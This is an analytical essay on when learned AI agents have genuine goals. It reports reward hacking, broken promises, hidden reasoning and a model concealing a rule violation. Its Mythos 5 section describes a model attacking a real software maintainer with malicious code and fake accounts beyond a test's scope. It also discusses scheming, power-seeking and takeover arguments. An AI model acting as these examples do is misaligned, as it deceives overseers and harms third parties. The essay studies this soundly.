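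Researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other's, these preferences were reversed. Each copy was then given a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, although it needed the tool to finish. The table shows how often copies from an early and a late stage of o3's training broke the promise.

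| Stage of training | Documents: grader rewards finishing | Documents: grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The last column shows the difference in log-odds between the two copies, a measure the researchers used in their other experiments. If *p* is how often the model does something, its log-odds are ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). Unlike a difference in percentages, this gap doesn't have to shrink as the rates get close to 0% or 100%.

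This is the nearest thing to a devaluation test for a language model. Like Adams's rats with their spoiled food, the model learned away from the task that breaking promises no longer won approval, and was then tested on the task. The documents described only what graders and leaders prefer and never showed a model acting on those preferences, so there was no behaviour to copy. They changed *which* action wins approval but not the value of approval, so the experiment is even closer to letting C watch the keeper move food to the dark alcove. A direct response to the cue would have stayed the same in either case.

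When the documents said the grader rewarded finishing the task, the late model broke its promise about as often as it had before reading any documents. The rate changed greatly when they said the grader rewarded honesty. Obedience to OpenAI's leadership can't explain this change, because in that case the leadership wanted the task finished.

The documents had to describe two authorities with conflicting preferences. In early trials they described only one, and models inferred that the others would agree with it, so a model that started writing code the way the grader liked might have been trying to please users. The researchers did not state the grader's preference in the prompt because models often recognised such prompts as tests. One model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

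In a broader experiment, the documents were about harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 sets of tasks, o3 increasingly sided with the grader over users, leadership and a fictional EU law as training went on. Its choices between the other three changed comparatively little, so it wasn't just getting better at absorbing documents.

The method also picked out models whose aims the researchers already knew. One model, trained to please graders, followed the grader's coding style over the user's by 81 percentage points on short tasks. Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety group, had trained another model on coding tasks, and it had learned to cheat by editing the tests. Its average shift toward the grader's preference was 86 points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training. In a second model that had learned to cheat, the shift rose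 only from 2 points to 15. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so at least the first of these two cheating models had learned something more general than how to edit tests.

The evidence that reward-seeking grows comes from only one training run of a model without safety training. Training on documents may have changed more than the intended beliefs. Models also sometimes failed to recall the documents during a task, so a small effect needn't mean that a model ignores its grader. But the contrast between 87% and 9% is hard to explain unless beliefs about the grader helped cause the late model's behaviour.

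*a toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* describes a simpler test on the same training run. The prompt asked for one kind of number, and a hint suggested that another kind would score higher. Later versions of the model followed the hint more often, even when the researchers renamed the field that mentioned reward or wrote the hint in Brainfuck, an almost unreadable programming language. A familiar trigger can't easily explain the Brainfuck result, because the model had to work out what the hint meant before acting on it.

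None of these tests shows why a model wants its grader's approval. The model might value approval for its own sake, as B values light, or as a way to avoid retraining and protect some other goal. Højmark and colleagues deliberately count both as reward-seeking because, when someone is watching, both kinds of model do what they think the grader rewards.

### A grader as a trigger

A representation of the grader can affect behaviour without giving the model a represented reason. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that a version of the model often represented during coding tasks that something would grade it, usually without saying so. In most cases it only represented the grader's presence, but in some it seemed to consider how to satisfy the grader. When researchers *steered* the model, adding a direction to its internal activity to suppress the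 idea of being graded, certain habits that graders had encouraged became less common, such as flagging minor decisions as judgement calls.

That intervention shows that the representation helps cause those habits. But the idea of being graded could simply trigger a trained style. To show that the model adopts the style *because graders like it*, researchers would have to change what the model thinks graders like and see whether its style changes.

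*Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* compares the activity of the model Qwen3.6-27B on prompts saying that a script would check the answer with its activity on prompts saying that a person would evaluate it, and uses the difference to steer the model. Steering toward the script made the model more willing to kill someone in a fictional scenario and less agreeable in ordinary conversation. The paper finds no obvious reason why an automatic grader would reward either change, and suggests that the model may be taking on a different personality.

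If they are right, the idea of an automatic grader influences the model much as the dreadful thought influenced Davidson's climber. It causes the behaviour, but the behaviour doesn't suit what the model represents. A commenter on the post also separated two ideas that the direction mixes, that a machine does the grading and that only correctness counts. In the commenter's version of the killing scenario, steering along the second idea alone raised the rate from 22% to 92%.

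In *models may behave differently in graded episodes* (2026), the blogger nostalgebraist draws a related distinction between "reward-instilled reflexes" and "flexible reward-pursuit". One example is that Claude Opus models exaggerate how well a task has gone. According to nostalgebraist, it is easy to get Opus to understand that a user dislikes this but nearly impossible to get it to stop. If so, its understanding is an idle representation, and Opus resembles agent D.

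This is one user's experience and not an experiment, and it may devalue the wrong outcome. A model that wants to please the user loses its reason to exaggerate when it learns that the user hates exaggeration, but a model that wants to please a grader loses that reason only if it expects the grader to take the complaint into account. In the comments, one of the researchers behind the document experiment cited that experiment as evidence that models adapt to what they think graders want. The blogger already accepted this and argued that models' behavior depends on context. A single model could well act on reflex in conversation and pursue reward flexibly in tasks that resemble its training.

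### Revising the goal itself

In these experiments, models changed their beliefs about what would earn approval. A model that can reason about its goals might also change its beliefs about what those goals are. C can't do this, because the value it puts on food is a number that it never questions. But a language model's goal may consist partly of a description, such as "I am here to help the user" or "I need to pass the tests", and evidence can count for or against such a description.

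Such a model may have read about how companies train models and what they hope to achieve, and it can also use its own behaviour as evidence of its goal. Training often fits several goals equally well, as training in CoinRun fitted both getting the coin and reaching the end of the level. The model could therefore conclude that it had been wrong about its real goal, and start to pursue the real one without further training. Its good behaviour up to then would give its developers little evidence of what it would do next.

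There is little direct evidence of this so far. The most suggestive evidence is a transcript that Højmark and colleagues selected as an illustration. In it, a late version of o3 recalls that the leadership demands honesty, considers how the task is probably scored, and writes, "Given we are ChatGPT scoring this, we want to complete the task." It then breaks its promise. The model seems to infer its goal from how it will be graded, though the inference it wrote may not have caused the action.

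If Opus can agree that it should stop exaggerating and still exaggerate, a model could also conclude that it has a new goal and still behave as before. Because of the regress about reasons, some process that the model doesn't represent has to weigh the evidence and act on the result. Training shapes that process too, so training may limit which goals the model could adopt by reasoning.

A model that had been chasing high scores might realise that its developers only meant the scores as a sign of good work, and revise its goal for the better by starting to care about the work. Højmark and colleagues worry about a different change that would look very similar from outside. When developers train a reward-seeking model to behave honestly, it may learn only that graders reward honesty in situations like those in training. It would then still be seeking reward, with better information about what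 graders reward.

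## When the stated reason is not the cause of the action

An agent that can talk may be wrong about why it did something. Suppose C and D learn to speak, and each says it walked to the lit alcove because the light means there is probably food there. C's explanation is true, because its knowledge of this relation caused it to walk there. D also knows the relation, but its explanation is false because that knowledge played no part in causing its walk.

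Even A could give this answer if we added a narrator, a separate process that monitors what A does and supplies a sensible reason when asked. The narrator needs no more information about A's workings than a bystander has. Nothing in A relates light to food until we ask, so the narrator makes up the reason after A has acted.

All three explanations sound the same. Overwriting the stored odds before the walk changes both where C goes and what it says, but changes only what D says. A has no stored odds to overwrite until we ask the question.

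### Four identical pairs of stockings

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson presented evidence that people often work like A's narrator. In one experiment, 52 shoppers judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the experimenters asked directly whether position could have affected it, nearly everyone said no.

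Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their own behaviour with the same commonsense theories they would apply to anyone else's. These explanations are often correct, because the commonsense cause is often the real one. But the person may have no better access to that cause than an observer does.

The shoppers in the experiment may still have acted on the reasons they gave. A shopper might have worked from left to right, come to think that the last pair felt softest, and chosen it for that reason. Position would then have caused her choice by causing her belief. She would be right about why she chose the pair and wrong only about why she thought it was softest. We could test this by telling shoppers beforehand that all four pairs are the same. If a belief about quality was causing the choice, the preference for pairs on the right should mostly disappear.

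### Hints that models follow without mentioning

Researchers have run a similar experiment on *reasoning models*, language models that write out their working before they answer. In Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), researchers gave models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to one answer. One kind of hint was a remark that a professor favoured that answer, and another was a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to it. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its working mentioned the hint, allowing for answers that would have changed by chance.

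When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned it 25% of the time on average, compared with 39% for DeepSeek's R1. For hints about unauthorised access, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Reasoning that omitted the hints was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned them, so the models weren't omitting them to save space.

The researchers also trained a model on questions where the hint pointed to a wrong answer, and rewarded it for choosing that answer. It learned to take the hinted answer more than 99% of the time, but in most of these setups it mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. Sometimes it made up an argument for why the wrong answer was right. All these models are old, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones, but the same problem of interpretation arises whenever a model uses a cue without mentioning it.

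When a model doesn't mention a hint that influenced its answer, this suggests a direct cue response, because a model that simply reacts to a hint has no reasoning about it to write down. But the model might also have taken the hint as good evidence without writing that down, or the hint might have made one option look more convincing, as position may have done for the shoppers. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score by a shortcut the designers didn't want. If that signal is also present when the model's written reasoning never mentions a shortcut, then a model can represent something about a shortcut without mentioning it, although the signal might not affect what the model does.

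Even a model that mentions the hint may not have followed it for the reason it gives. A model that writes "the professor is probably right" might have followed the professor's hint even if it had good reason to think the professor was usually wrong.

A better test is to change how reliable the hint is. Suppose researchers tell the model that hints in this set of questions are wrong nine times in ten. With four options, the hinted answer is right 10% of the time and each of the others 30% on average. A model that treats hints as evidence should start to avoid the hinted answer, while one that responds directly to the hint should keep choosing it. This test works whether or not the model mentions the hint.

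### A penalty that removed the words

Training can change what a model writes about its actions more than it changes the actions. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for reward hacking was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results. Words related to hacking became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

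If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Under the penalty, the hacks the model discussed would then have fallen by only a tenth, from about 89 to 80, while silent hacks quadrupled from about 11 to 46. Anyone who judged the model by how often it used words about hacking would have thought it was improving.

In a comparable run where the model's reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before. So the penalty, rather than training in general, probably caused the model to stop mentioning them in the other run.

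The model may still have been working out its shortcuts without writing this down. Or repetition may have turned them into habits that no longer needed working out, just as C's plan became a habit after a year of walking to the light. The written reasoning would look the same either way, but a devaluation test could show which happened.

### A maintainer who was real

A model can sometimes state a fact that should stop it and still carry on. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model was asked to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, but it also had access to the real internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), it went beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst case it submitted malicious code to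 a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. Mythos 5 had described the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed this run from just before the attack, with a simulator in place of the internet. On long tasks the model works from a summary of what it has done so far, so the researchers could edit the summary to change what the model had apparently learned. They removed misleading words like "persona" and added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Then they either let the model continue or asked it about its situation.

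With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person. With all 16 additions, it still continued the attack in each of 25 replays, counting preparations as well as attempts. Five other models also often attacked in situations where they said attacking would do harm. For three of those five, this gap between what they said and did nearly disappeared when they were asked instead whether the maintainer was real, so the exact wording of the question matters.

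Mythos 5 appears to resemble D. It can say that a real person would be harmed, but this doesn't change what it does. There are several other explanations for this behavior.

The model may not have considered harm until someone asked about it. Explicit reasoning about harm appeared in only 11% to 57% of the runs with an attack, depending on the model. If the question prompted the judgement, the consideration was absent during the attack, rather than present but without effect on the action. A probe applied to the model's activity during the attack could help distinguish these two possibilities.

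Or Mythos 5 may have believed, while attacking, that the maintainer was simulated. The researchers also questioned it after each turn of the replays with all 16 additions, and it called the maintainer simulated more and more often as the replays went on. The additions changed what the model said at the start, but their effect seems to have worn off. On this explanation, Mythos 5 might have stopped if it had kept believing the maintainer was real.

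Mythos 5's arguments for believing that the maintainer was simulated were bad, though. In 90% of its answers about whether the maintainer was real, it cited a project file containing instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers have such files. In others it argued that the exercise must have a solution, so the maintainer must be part of it. Järviniemi and colleagues catalogued 15 kinds of invalid argument, all favouring the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They suspect *motivated reasoning*, in which the model's drive to finish its task influences what it concludes. If they are right, Mythos 5 is like the shopper who chose the "softest" stockings. Its stated belief didn't come from evidence about the maintainer, even though that belief may have caused the attack.

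In a review of separate incidents, Anthropic describes both this kind of biased reasoning and what it calls recklessness, a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. They need different remedies because a model whose only problem is biased reasoning would stop if it became convinced that its target was a person, while a reckless model would continue.

Harm might also carry some weight in the model's choice, but too little to stop the attack, just as C still walks to the light when the food has half its usual value. A small effect is hard to see when a model attacks every time. A true attack rate of 90% would still produce 25 attacks out of 25 about 7% of the time. Researchers could look for a weak effect by giving the model another promising way to complete the task, so that its baseline attack rate was only about half.

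Finally, the replays *were* simulated, and a model that noticed this would be right to expect no harm. Järviniemi and colleagues think this matters a great deal for GPT-6 Astra, so they left it out of their main comparison, but they think it matters little for Mythos 5. In a separate set of simulated challenges, Mythos 5 stated in fewer than 10% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated.

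Attacks fell sharply, to 3 of 25 replays, when the researchers added a section to the summary telling Mythos 5 not to attack, on top of the 16 other additions. So the model was reading the summary, and an instruction in it could stop the attack. The model responded much more to that instruction than to the facts that made attacking wrong. I think this is the best evidence that those facts had little effect on what it did, although the instruction may also have worked by keeping the model from persuading itself that the maintainer was part of the exercise.

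*Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?* describes a smaller case, in an agent taken from an official Google tutorial. After one of its tools returned an unexpected response, Gemini 3 identified in its reasoning both the relevant rule and a way to comply. It then broke the rule and concealed this from the user. Knowing the rule didn't prevent the violation, but it probably explains the concealment, since without the rule there would have been nothing to hide.

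### Training models to report their objectives

Developers could try to make models better at reporting what they are trying to do. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges, none of them about objectives. In each, the model answered a factual question, correctly or not, and then truthfully reported whether its answer was correct.

The researchers then gave the model longer tasks, with instructions to pursue a secret objective and keep it confidential. In one task, it was supposed to book travel for a group of visitors while secretly using only American Airlines, which was far more expensive. Afterwards they asked the model whether it had a hidden objective. The original GPT-4.1 always denied it, whereas the trained version almost always admitted it and rarely confessed to an objective it didn't have. The trained version's F1 score was 0.98,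 against 0 for the original. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of hidden objectives that the questioning catches with the share of confessions that are true. Follow-up questions recovered between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task.

However, a confession counted as correct if the confessed objective was in the model's instructions, whether or not the model had carried it out. Completion rates ranged from 45% to 100%, yet the model reported its objectives almost perfectly. Li and colleagues say that the method elicits what the model was told to do. Some of the incomplete runs were presumably failed attempts, but a model that ignored its secret instructions could also pass by reciting them, so D would do well on this test.

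The training changed what the model said about its instructions but did not noticeably change how likely it was to complete its hidden objectives. Objectives that come from training are probably harder to report, since the model has no instructions to recite. The add-on that researchers tried on the Llama model revealed only a minority of its trained behaviours.

Researchers could train a model to report its *operative* reasons by scoring each report against an experiment. They could give the model several instructions, remove them one at a time, and see which removals change what it does. The model would get credit for naming the instructions whose removal changed its behavior and lose credit for naming others, even though all of them were in its prompt.

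### Changing the reason and watching the action

A stated reason is operative if changing what the agent believes about it, while keeping the cue the same, changes what the agent does in a way that fits the new belief. The new belief has to last until the agent acts, and the replays with Mythos 5 show how hard this can be to achieve.

In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to a task that tempts models to cheat, telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it, while Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% and 53%. These are tentative results from a couple of days' work, but they suggest that a belief about being tested affects the newer model much more than the older one. If Fable 5.2 explained its restraint only by saying that cheating is dishonest,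 it would leave out what seems to be an important cause, its belief that it was being tested.

The line might also simply trigger careful behaviour, as the idea of an automatic grader can trigger a different style. A second version of the line could test this by stating that the benchmark rewards the highest score, however the model gets it. If Fable 5.2 then went back to cheating, it would be responding to what the test rewards, not just to the mention of a test.

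The same method can check a model's reasons for not doing something. Järviniemi and colleagues ran models through 100 simulated hacking challenges in which they could attack outsiders. Opus 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 1% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none. When they held back, Opus 5 mostly wrote that an attack would be harmful or out of scope, while GPT-5.5 mostly wrote about practical obstacles. If those were their real reasons, removing the obstacles should make GPT-5.5 attack more often and make little difference to Opus 5.

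## When it is right to attribute a goal to a learned agent

We say that people have goals because it helps us predict what they will do. When we take what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the *intentional stance*, we treat something as a rational agent, work out what it should believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. He argued that anything whose behavior we can reliably predict this way really does have beliefs and goals, whatever it is made of.

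The blogger Violet Hour illustrates the stance in *Two Tales of AI Takeover* (2024). A rat has learned to take three steps to a lever and press it when a note sounds. An experimenter then puts the rat six steps away. If we expect the rat to take six steps and press the lever, rather than take three and paw at the air, we are already treating it as an agent with a goal.

Dennett didn't think goals were fictions. He imagined a Martian who could chart the physical path of everything on Earth but knew nothing of beliefs and desires. In a passage quoted in Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*, he writes that successful predictions based on beliefs and desires would seem marvellous and inexplicable to the Martian. If a man driving home to dinner finds a road closed, he takes another one, and the prediction that he will get home still comes true. The Martian would miss the pattern that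 connects the two routes.

Almost any behaviour fits some goal. In the original room, "A wants food" predicts agent A's behaviour perfectly, and "A wants to face the light and push" still predicts it after every change. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) prove a general result of this kind in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*. They let an observer attribute any combination of goal and beliefs to a system, as long as the system's behaviour would be the best way to achieve that goal if those beliefs were true. Every system fits at least one combination, though it may be a trivial one. For example, a stone behaves optimally if it "believes" that it will succeed whatever it does. Most systems fit many combinations, and McGregor and colleagues welcome this because they regard attributing a goal as an observer's choice.

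### Mice, black holes and something yellow

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They criticise, among other things, a definition from MacDermott and colleagues (2024), which counts an agent as directed at a goal to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by assuming it is optimising for that goal.

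Rajcic and Søgaard apply this to a mouse that may or may not want cheese. If the maze contains no cheese, every path is equally good, so wandering looks the same as searching. If a black hole replaces the cheese, the mouse falls in whichever way it turns, so its path doesn't show whether it wants cheese. An agent's behaviour can't reveal a goal if it has no effect on whether the goal is met. That is a good reason to choose experiments carefully, but an experimenter can always test the mouse in a maze that contains cheese.

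Their objection about detail is harder to answer. A mouse that goes for cheese might want that particular piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and it might or might not go for cheese that it could eat only tomorrow. An experimenter can test each of these possibilities, by swapping the cheese or feeding the mouse first, but no set of tests will rule out every alternative, just as C's behaviour left open whether it wanted food or calories. Observers still can't attribute whatever goal they like. Nobody who has watched agent C stay away from a lit alcove that it knows is empty can reasonably say that C wants light.

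Rajcic and Søgaard think looking inside the agent raises new problems. Different systems can pursue the same goal through different mechanisms, and part of a goal may lie outside the agent. For example, a mouse might have learned to find cheese while being aware only of searching for something yellow. It helps to separate what training selected the mouse for, which is finding cheese, from what the mouse represents, which is yellow. We can call either one its goal, but they lead to different predictions about what the mouse will do in a maze with a lemon in it.

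They also trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance, and they conclude that networks don't encode goals directly. But these networks only sorted data points and never acted on anything. The classifier also had to find a code that all the networks shared, although separately trained networks can store the same thing in different ways. Researchers could redirect the Sokoban network's plans because they had first worked out how that network stored them. The experiment is evidence against a universal goal detector, but we can infer little from it about whether a given network represents a goal.

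Rajcic and Søgaard recommend watching how agents behave in realistic simulations instead of measuring their goals. They acknowledge that people's uses of AI will keep changing, so the simulations may not resemble later conditions.

### From familiar cases to new ones

In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* (2018), the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argues that the point of saying an agent has a goal is to predict what it will do in new circumstances. He compares two programs that play tic-tac-toe identically. One searches for the best move under the rules, and the other looks up each move in a table. If the rules change so that three in a row loses, the first program still plays perfectly and the second loses to almost anyone.

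Shah later used this point against Dennett's stance in a comment on *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (jbkjr, 2021). Arguments that AI could cause human extinction are forecasts about a situation that nobody has observed. Treating a system as an agent may have predicted its behavior well so far, but Shah asks why it should keep doing so in a situation where it predicts catastrophe. Shah thinks the forecast needs other support, such as details of the system's mechanism or evidence about the kinds of systems that training tends to produce.

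jbkjr replied that we can require an account of a system's goals to predict its behaviour in new conditions too. To build an account that does, we would have to match the real causes of the behaviour as closely as possible. The stance would then tell us what we mean by "agent", and facts about the mechanism would tell us when to rely on it. Shah agreed. This seems the right way to divide the work, and it gives up the idea that successful prediction is enough by itself.

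Anthropic's *persona selection model* (2026) is an example of the stance. It treats an AI assistant as a character simulated by a language model, and predicts what the assistant will do from the character's traits. Anthropic is less sure whether later training also gives the system goals that don't belong to the character, or whether the approach will keep working as companies do more of that training.

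### Goals as parts of the machine

Realists about goals look for them in an agent's mechanism. In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* (2021), Mark Xu compares goal-directedness with honesty. A person is behaviourally honest if she tends to tell the truth, and mechanistically honest if she values telling it. Similarly, an agent is *mechanistically goal-directed* to the extent that we can separate it into a goal and a process that optimises for that goal.

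Xu conjectures that, under suitable assumptions, agents that behave as if they have goals will also have this structure. He leaves open whether a large collection of rules of thumb could do as well. Richens and Everitt's theorems don't settle this, because they show that an adaptable agent's policy encodes a causal model but not that the agent uses one.

Shea (2025), in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose*, argues that realists have overlooked the requirement that an agent trade its goals off against each other in a fairly stable way. Shea's example is a person at a buffet who wants both food and the respect of her friends. If the balance between these kept changing, one action would undo what she had just achieved with another.

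Something similar could happen to C. Suppose it also wants warmth, and there is a heater in the dark alcove. If C's preference between food and warmth flipped every few seconds, it would set off for the food, turn back for the heater, and turn again, without reaching either. It would have a represented reason for every turn, but saying that it wanted food would do little to help us predict where it would end up.

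Dennett's stance excludes this case automatically, because no stable goal would predict C's path. Realists have to add a coherence requirement. Shea thinks this requirement matters more as agents become more sophisticated, since they have more ways to undermine themselves. He treats coherence as a matter of degree and notes that substantial incoherence is normal in people.

It is therefore right to attribute a goal to an agent for a certain range of conditions. Within the tested range, it is enough that the goal successfully predicts the agent's behaviour. Beyond that range, we need evidence about what causes the behaviour, either from inside the agent or from tests that separate the possible causes.

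Proposals to regulate AI systems according to their goals can misjudge which systems have them. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a protocol by Chiappetta and Mahari that rates a system's purpose on a scale, as a threshold for managing risk. At level 0 the system has no representation of a goal and is purely reactive, and at level 4 it sustains self-directed agency across contexts. The evaluation tests whether the system sticks to its goal under ambiguity and resists attempts to redirect it. But A keeps walking to the light even after watching the keeper move the food, while C changes direction at once, so a test of persistence could easily rate A higher even though it is the reactive agent.

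### Three predictions

An agent that follows a cue because it represents the cue as a sign of its goal should use new means to that goal, stop following the cue when it is no longer a sign, and use other signs it has only been told about. The table applies this to the alcoves. In each case, the agent has been told about the change but has not experienced it.

| Change | A: direct cue response | B: values the light | C: takes light as a sign of food |
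| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A cart makes the trip easier | Walks to the light | Rides to the light | Rides to the lit alcove |
| The keeper now lights lamps at random | Walks to the light | Walks to the light | Ignores the lamp |
| A bell now marks the alcove with food, and the lamp means nothing | Walks to the light | Walks to the light | Goes to the bell |

The test in the first row distinguishes agents that pursue a goal from an agent that only reacts, and the other two tests distinguish the agent whose goal is food from the one whose goal is light. An agent that works out where the food is but has only a fixed routine for getting there would pass the second and third tests and fail the first.

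These predictions assume that the agent understands what it has been told, believes it, and uses it when it acts. D might repeat the news about the bell accurately and still walk to the lamp. Language models have shown the third kind of flexibility in at least one case, when late copies of OpenAI's o3 kept or broke a promise depending on what they had read about their grader.

### Seeking resources as means

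Two well-known arguments about AI risk depend on predictions of this kind. *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals* (Fourie, 2025) traces the first to Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom. This argument is that things such as resources, influence and staying in operation are useful for almost any final goal, so a sufficiently capable agent will tend to seek them.

Part of this argument is about the world, not the agent. If alcove doors jam, a toolbox would help A eat as much as it would help C. But A won't fetch one unless training has rewarded fetching toolboxes. To predict that an agent will seek a resource it has never used, we have to assume that it represents the resource as a means to its goal and acts on that representation.

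Even then, an agent won't do something just because it is useful for its goal. Suppose the door jams half the time, so that walking to the light is worth 0.25 to C. With a toolbox that always frees the door, the walk is worth 0.7. C will fetch the toolbox only if it loses less than 0.45 in value by doing so. *Two Tales of AI Takeover* makes the same point with a poorly guarded bank. Someone who likes money has some incentive to rob it, but will do so only if robbery is best given everything she values. Standard arguments that agents will seek power mostly show that they have some incentive to, but the frightening conclusion requires that seeking power be best given everything they value.

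Trained responses can produce some resource-seeking by themselves. The agent in Keys and Chests collected far more keys than it could use because keys had been useful in training. An agent like this will probably hoard familiar things after they stop being useful and ignore unfamiliar things even when they are useful. An agent with a represented reason will stop collecting familiar things once they no longer serve its goal and will seek unfamiliar things that do, although it may never stop collecting if more resources always serve that goal.

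The argument also depends on how long a goal lasts. Violet Hour describes an assistant that gets its goals from its instructions. If you ask it to make sure you arrive on time for a meeting next Thursday, it plans ahead and sets reminders. If it is given a scientific question in another session, it works on that instead. It has represented reasons in both sessions, but it isn't working toward a single outcome across them. Stories about AI takeover usually assume such an outcome, and Violet Hour finds the public arguments for that assumption weak.

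A reader replies in the comments that a short-lived goal could become long-lasting. A typo in the instructions for one copy of the assistant might give it a dangerous goal, and that copy could then hack into other computers and start more copies with the same instructions. The objection is fair, but it holds only if the first copy is a capable planner and cares about what happens after its session ends.

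### Complying for the sake of another goal

The second argument is about *scheming*. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Scheming AIs* (2023), asks whether a model might behave well in training because it has calculated that this will help it gain power later. Only some steps of the argument need a represented reason.

| Step | What would be enough |
| --- | --- |
| The model behaves well in training | Trained responses |
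| It has another goal that extends beyond training | A lasting goal, whether or not it began as a valued cue |
| It represents good behaviour as useful for that goal | A representation of means and end, even an idle one |
| It behaves well because of that representation | A represented reason |
| It stops when good behaviour is no longer useful | A represented reason, or a trained response if the signal is familiar |

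The fourth step is crucial because a model could have another goal, know that good behaviour serves it, and still behave well only out of habit. That model would be like D, and it might go on behaving well after it had an opportunity to do otherwise. Carlsmith points out that a schemer's good behaviour can't be completely hard-coded, because the schemer has to be ready to abandon it when such an opportunity comes.

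Training can produce behaviour that looks like the last step. Violet Hour mentions an Anthropic experiment in which researchers trained models to behave differently when a simple tag marked the prompt as coming from deployment. Such a model can respond to the tag without working out that its opportunity has arrived. It would probably miss a sign of deployment that it hadn't met in training, whereas a schemer could recognise one from a news article.

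Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* calls reward-seeking a natural hypothesis because wanting high scores is a simple goal that requires no unnecessary instrumental reasoning. The experiments on o3 are good evidence of reward-seeking, but not of a separate, lasting goal that approval serves. However, Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* warns that such motivations are unstable and could turn into longer-term misalignment while the systems are in use.

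Carlsmith suggests another reason to doubt that scheming is easy. In Carlsmith's example, Bob cares deeply about animals but works on a factory farm to donate his wages to animal charities, while Fred works there because he loves the job. Fred will probably do the job better, because Bob's compassion makes him gentler and more easily distracted, however hard he tries. If a model's values and skills are mixed together in the same way, a schemer might do worse in training than a model that likes its tasks, and training would then favour the model that likes its tasks. But Carlsmith also notes that spies often do good work for governments they despise.

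### Harm without a clear goal

The discussion so far has treated an agent's goal as separate from the machinery that pursues it. Carlsmith calls this *clean* goal-directedness. The agent has a "goal slot" and an engine of knowledge and reasoning, and the same engine would pursue a different goal if the contents of the slot changed. In *messy* goal-directedness, a tangle of impulses, habits and rules of thumb produces the behaviour, and it is hard to say which parts are goals and which are beliefs or skills.

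People are partly messy, in that they sometimes act on impulse or instinct rather than explicit reasoning. Someone may not want a cookie until she walks past the jar, and then take one before she has thought about it. A bond trader with good instincts can outperform one who reasons through every trade, although the same instincts might fail in another market. But people can also reason out how to do a completely new task. Carlsmith expects AI systems of roughly human ability to combine habits and explicit reasoning too, because reasoning helps with varied tasks and habits are faster in familiar ones.

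If so, training may have a harder time turning an honest model into a schemer than the clean picture suggests, since changing the contents of one slot wouldn't be enough. But messiness alone isn't very reassuring, because people are messy too and still seek power and deceive each other.

A direct response to a cue can also do serious harm. Suppose a coding agent has learned to delete whatever stops its tests from passing, and one day it deletes someone's only copy of their research. The agent can do this without wanting anything. Its behaviour might be easier to contain than a planner's, because it won't invent a way around a new safeguard. But explaining why the file matters won't help, whereas an agent that deleted files as a means to some goal might stop if it learned that deletion didn't serve that goal.

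### When a means becomes an end

An agent like B brings a different risk, because it can pursue a means very skillfully without pursuing the goal that the means was supposed to serve. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how developers might train such an agent by accident. Suppose Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and want to be healthy. An assistant that learns her preferences from her choices could easily conclude that she wants vegetables for their own sake.

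Common methods for learning a reward function from human choices make this mistake systematically. They show people short clips of behaviour and treat the preferred clip as the one containing more reward. But people also prefer clips because they end in a promising position. Marklund and colleagues prove that, if people choose between single steps this way and there is enough data covering every situation, the method learns how promising each situation is instead of how good it is in itself.

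Their main example has three situations. In the first, the agent waits, which is worth 0 per step. On each step it has a small chance ε of reaching the second, the means, which is worth −1. From there it can stay or move to the third, the end, which gives a large reward M. It then goes back to waiting.

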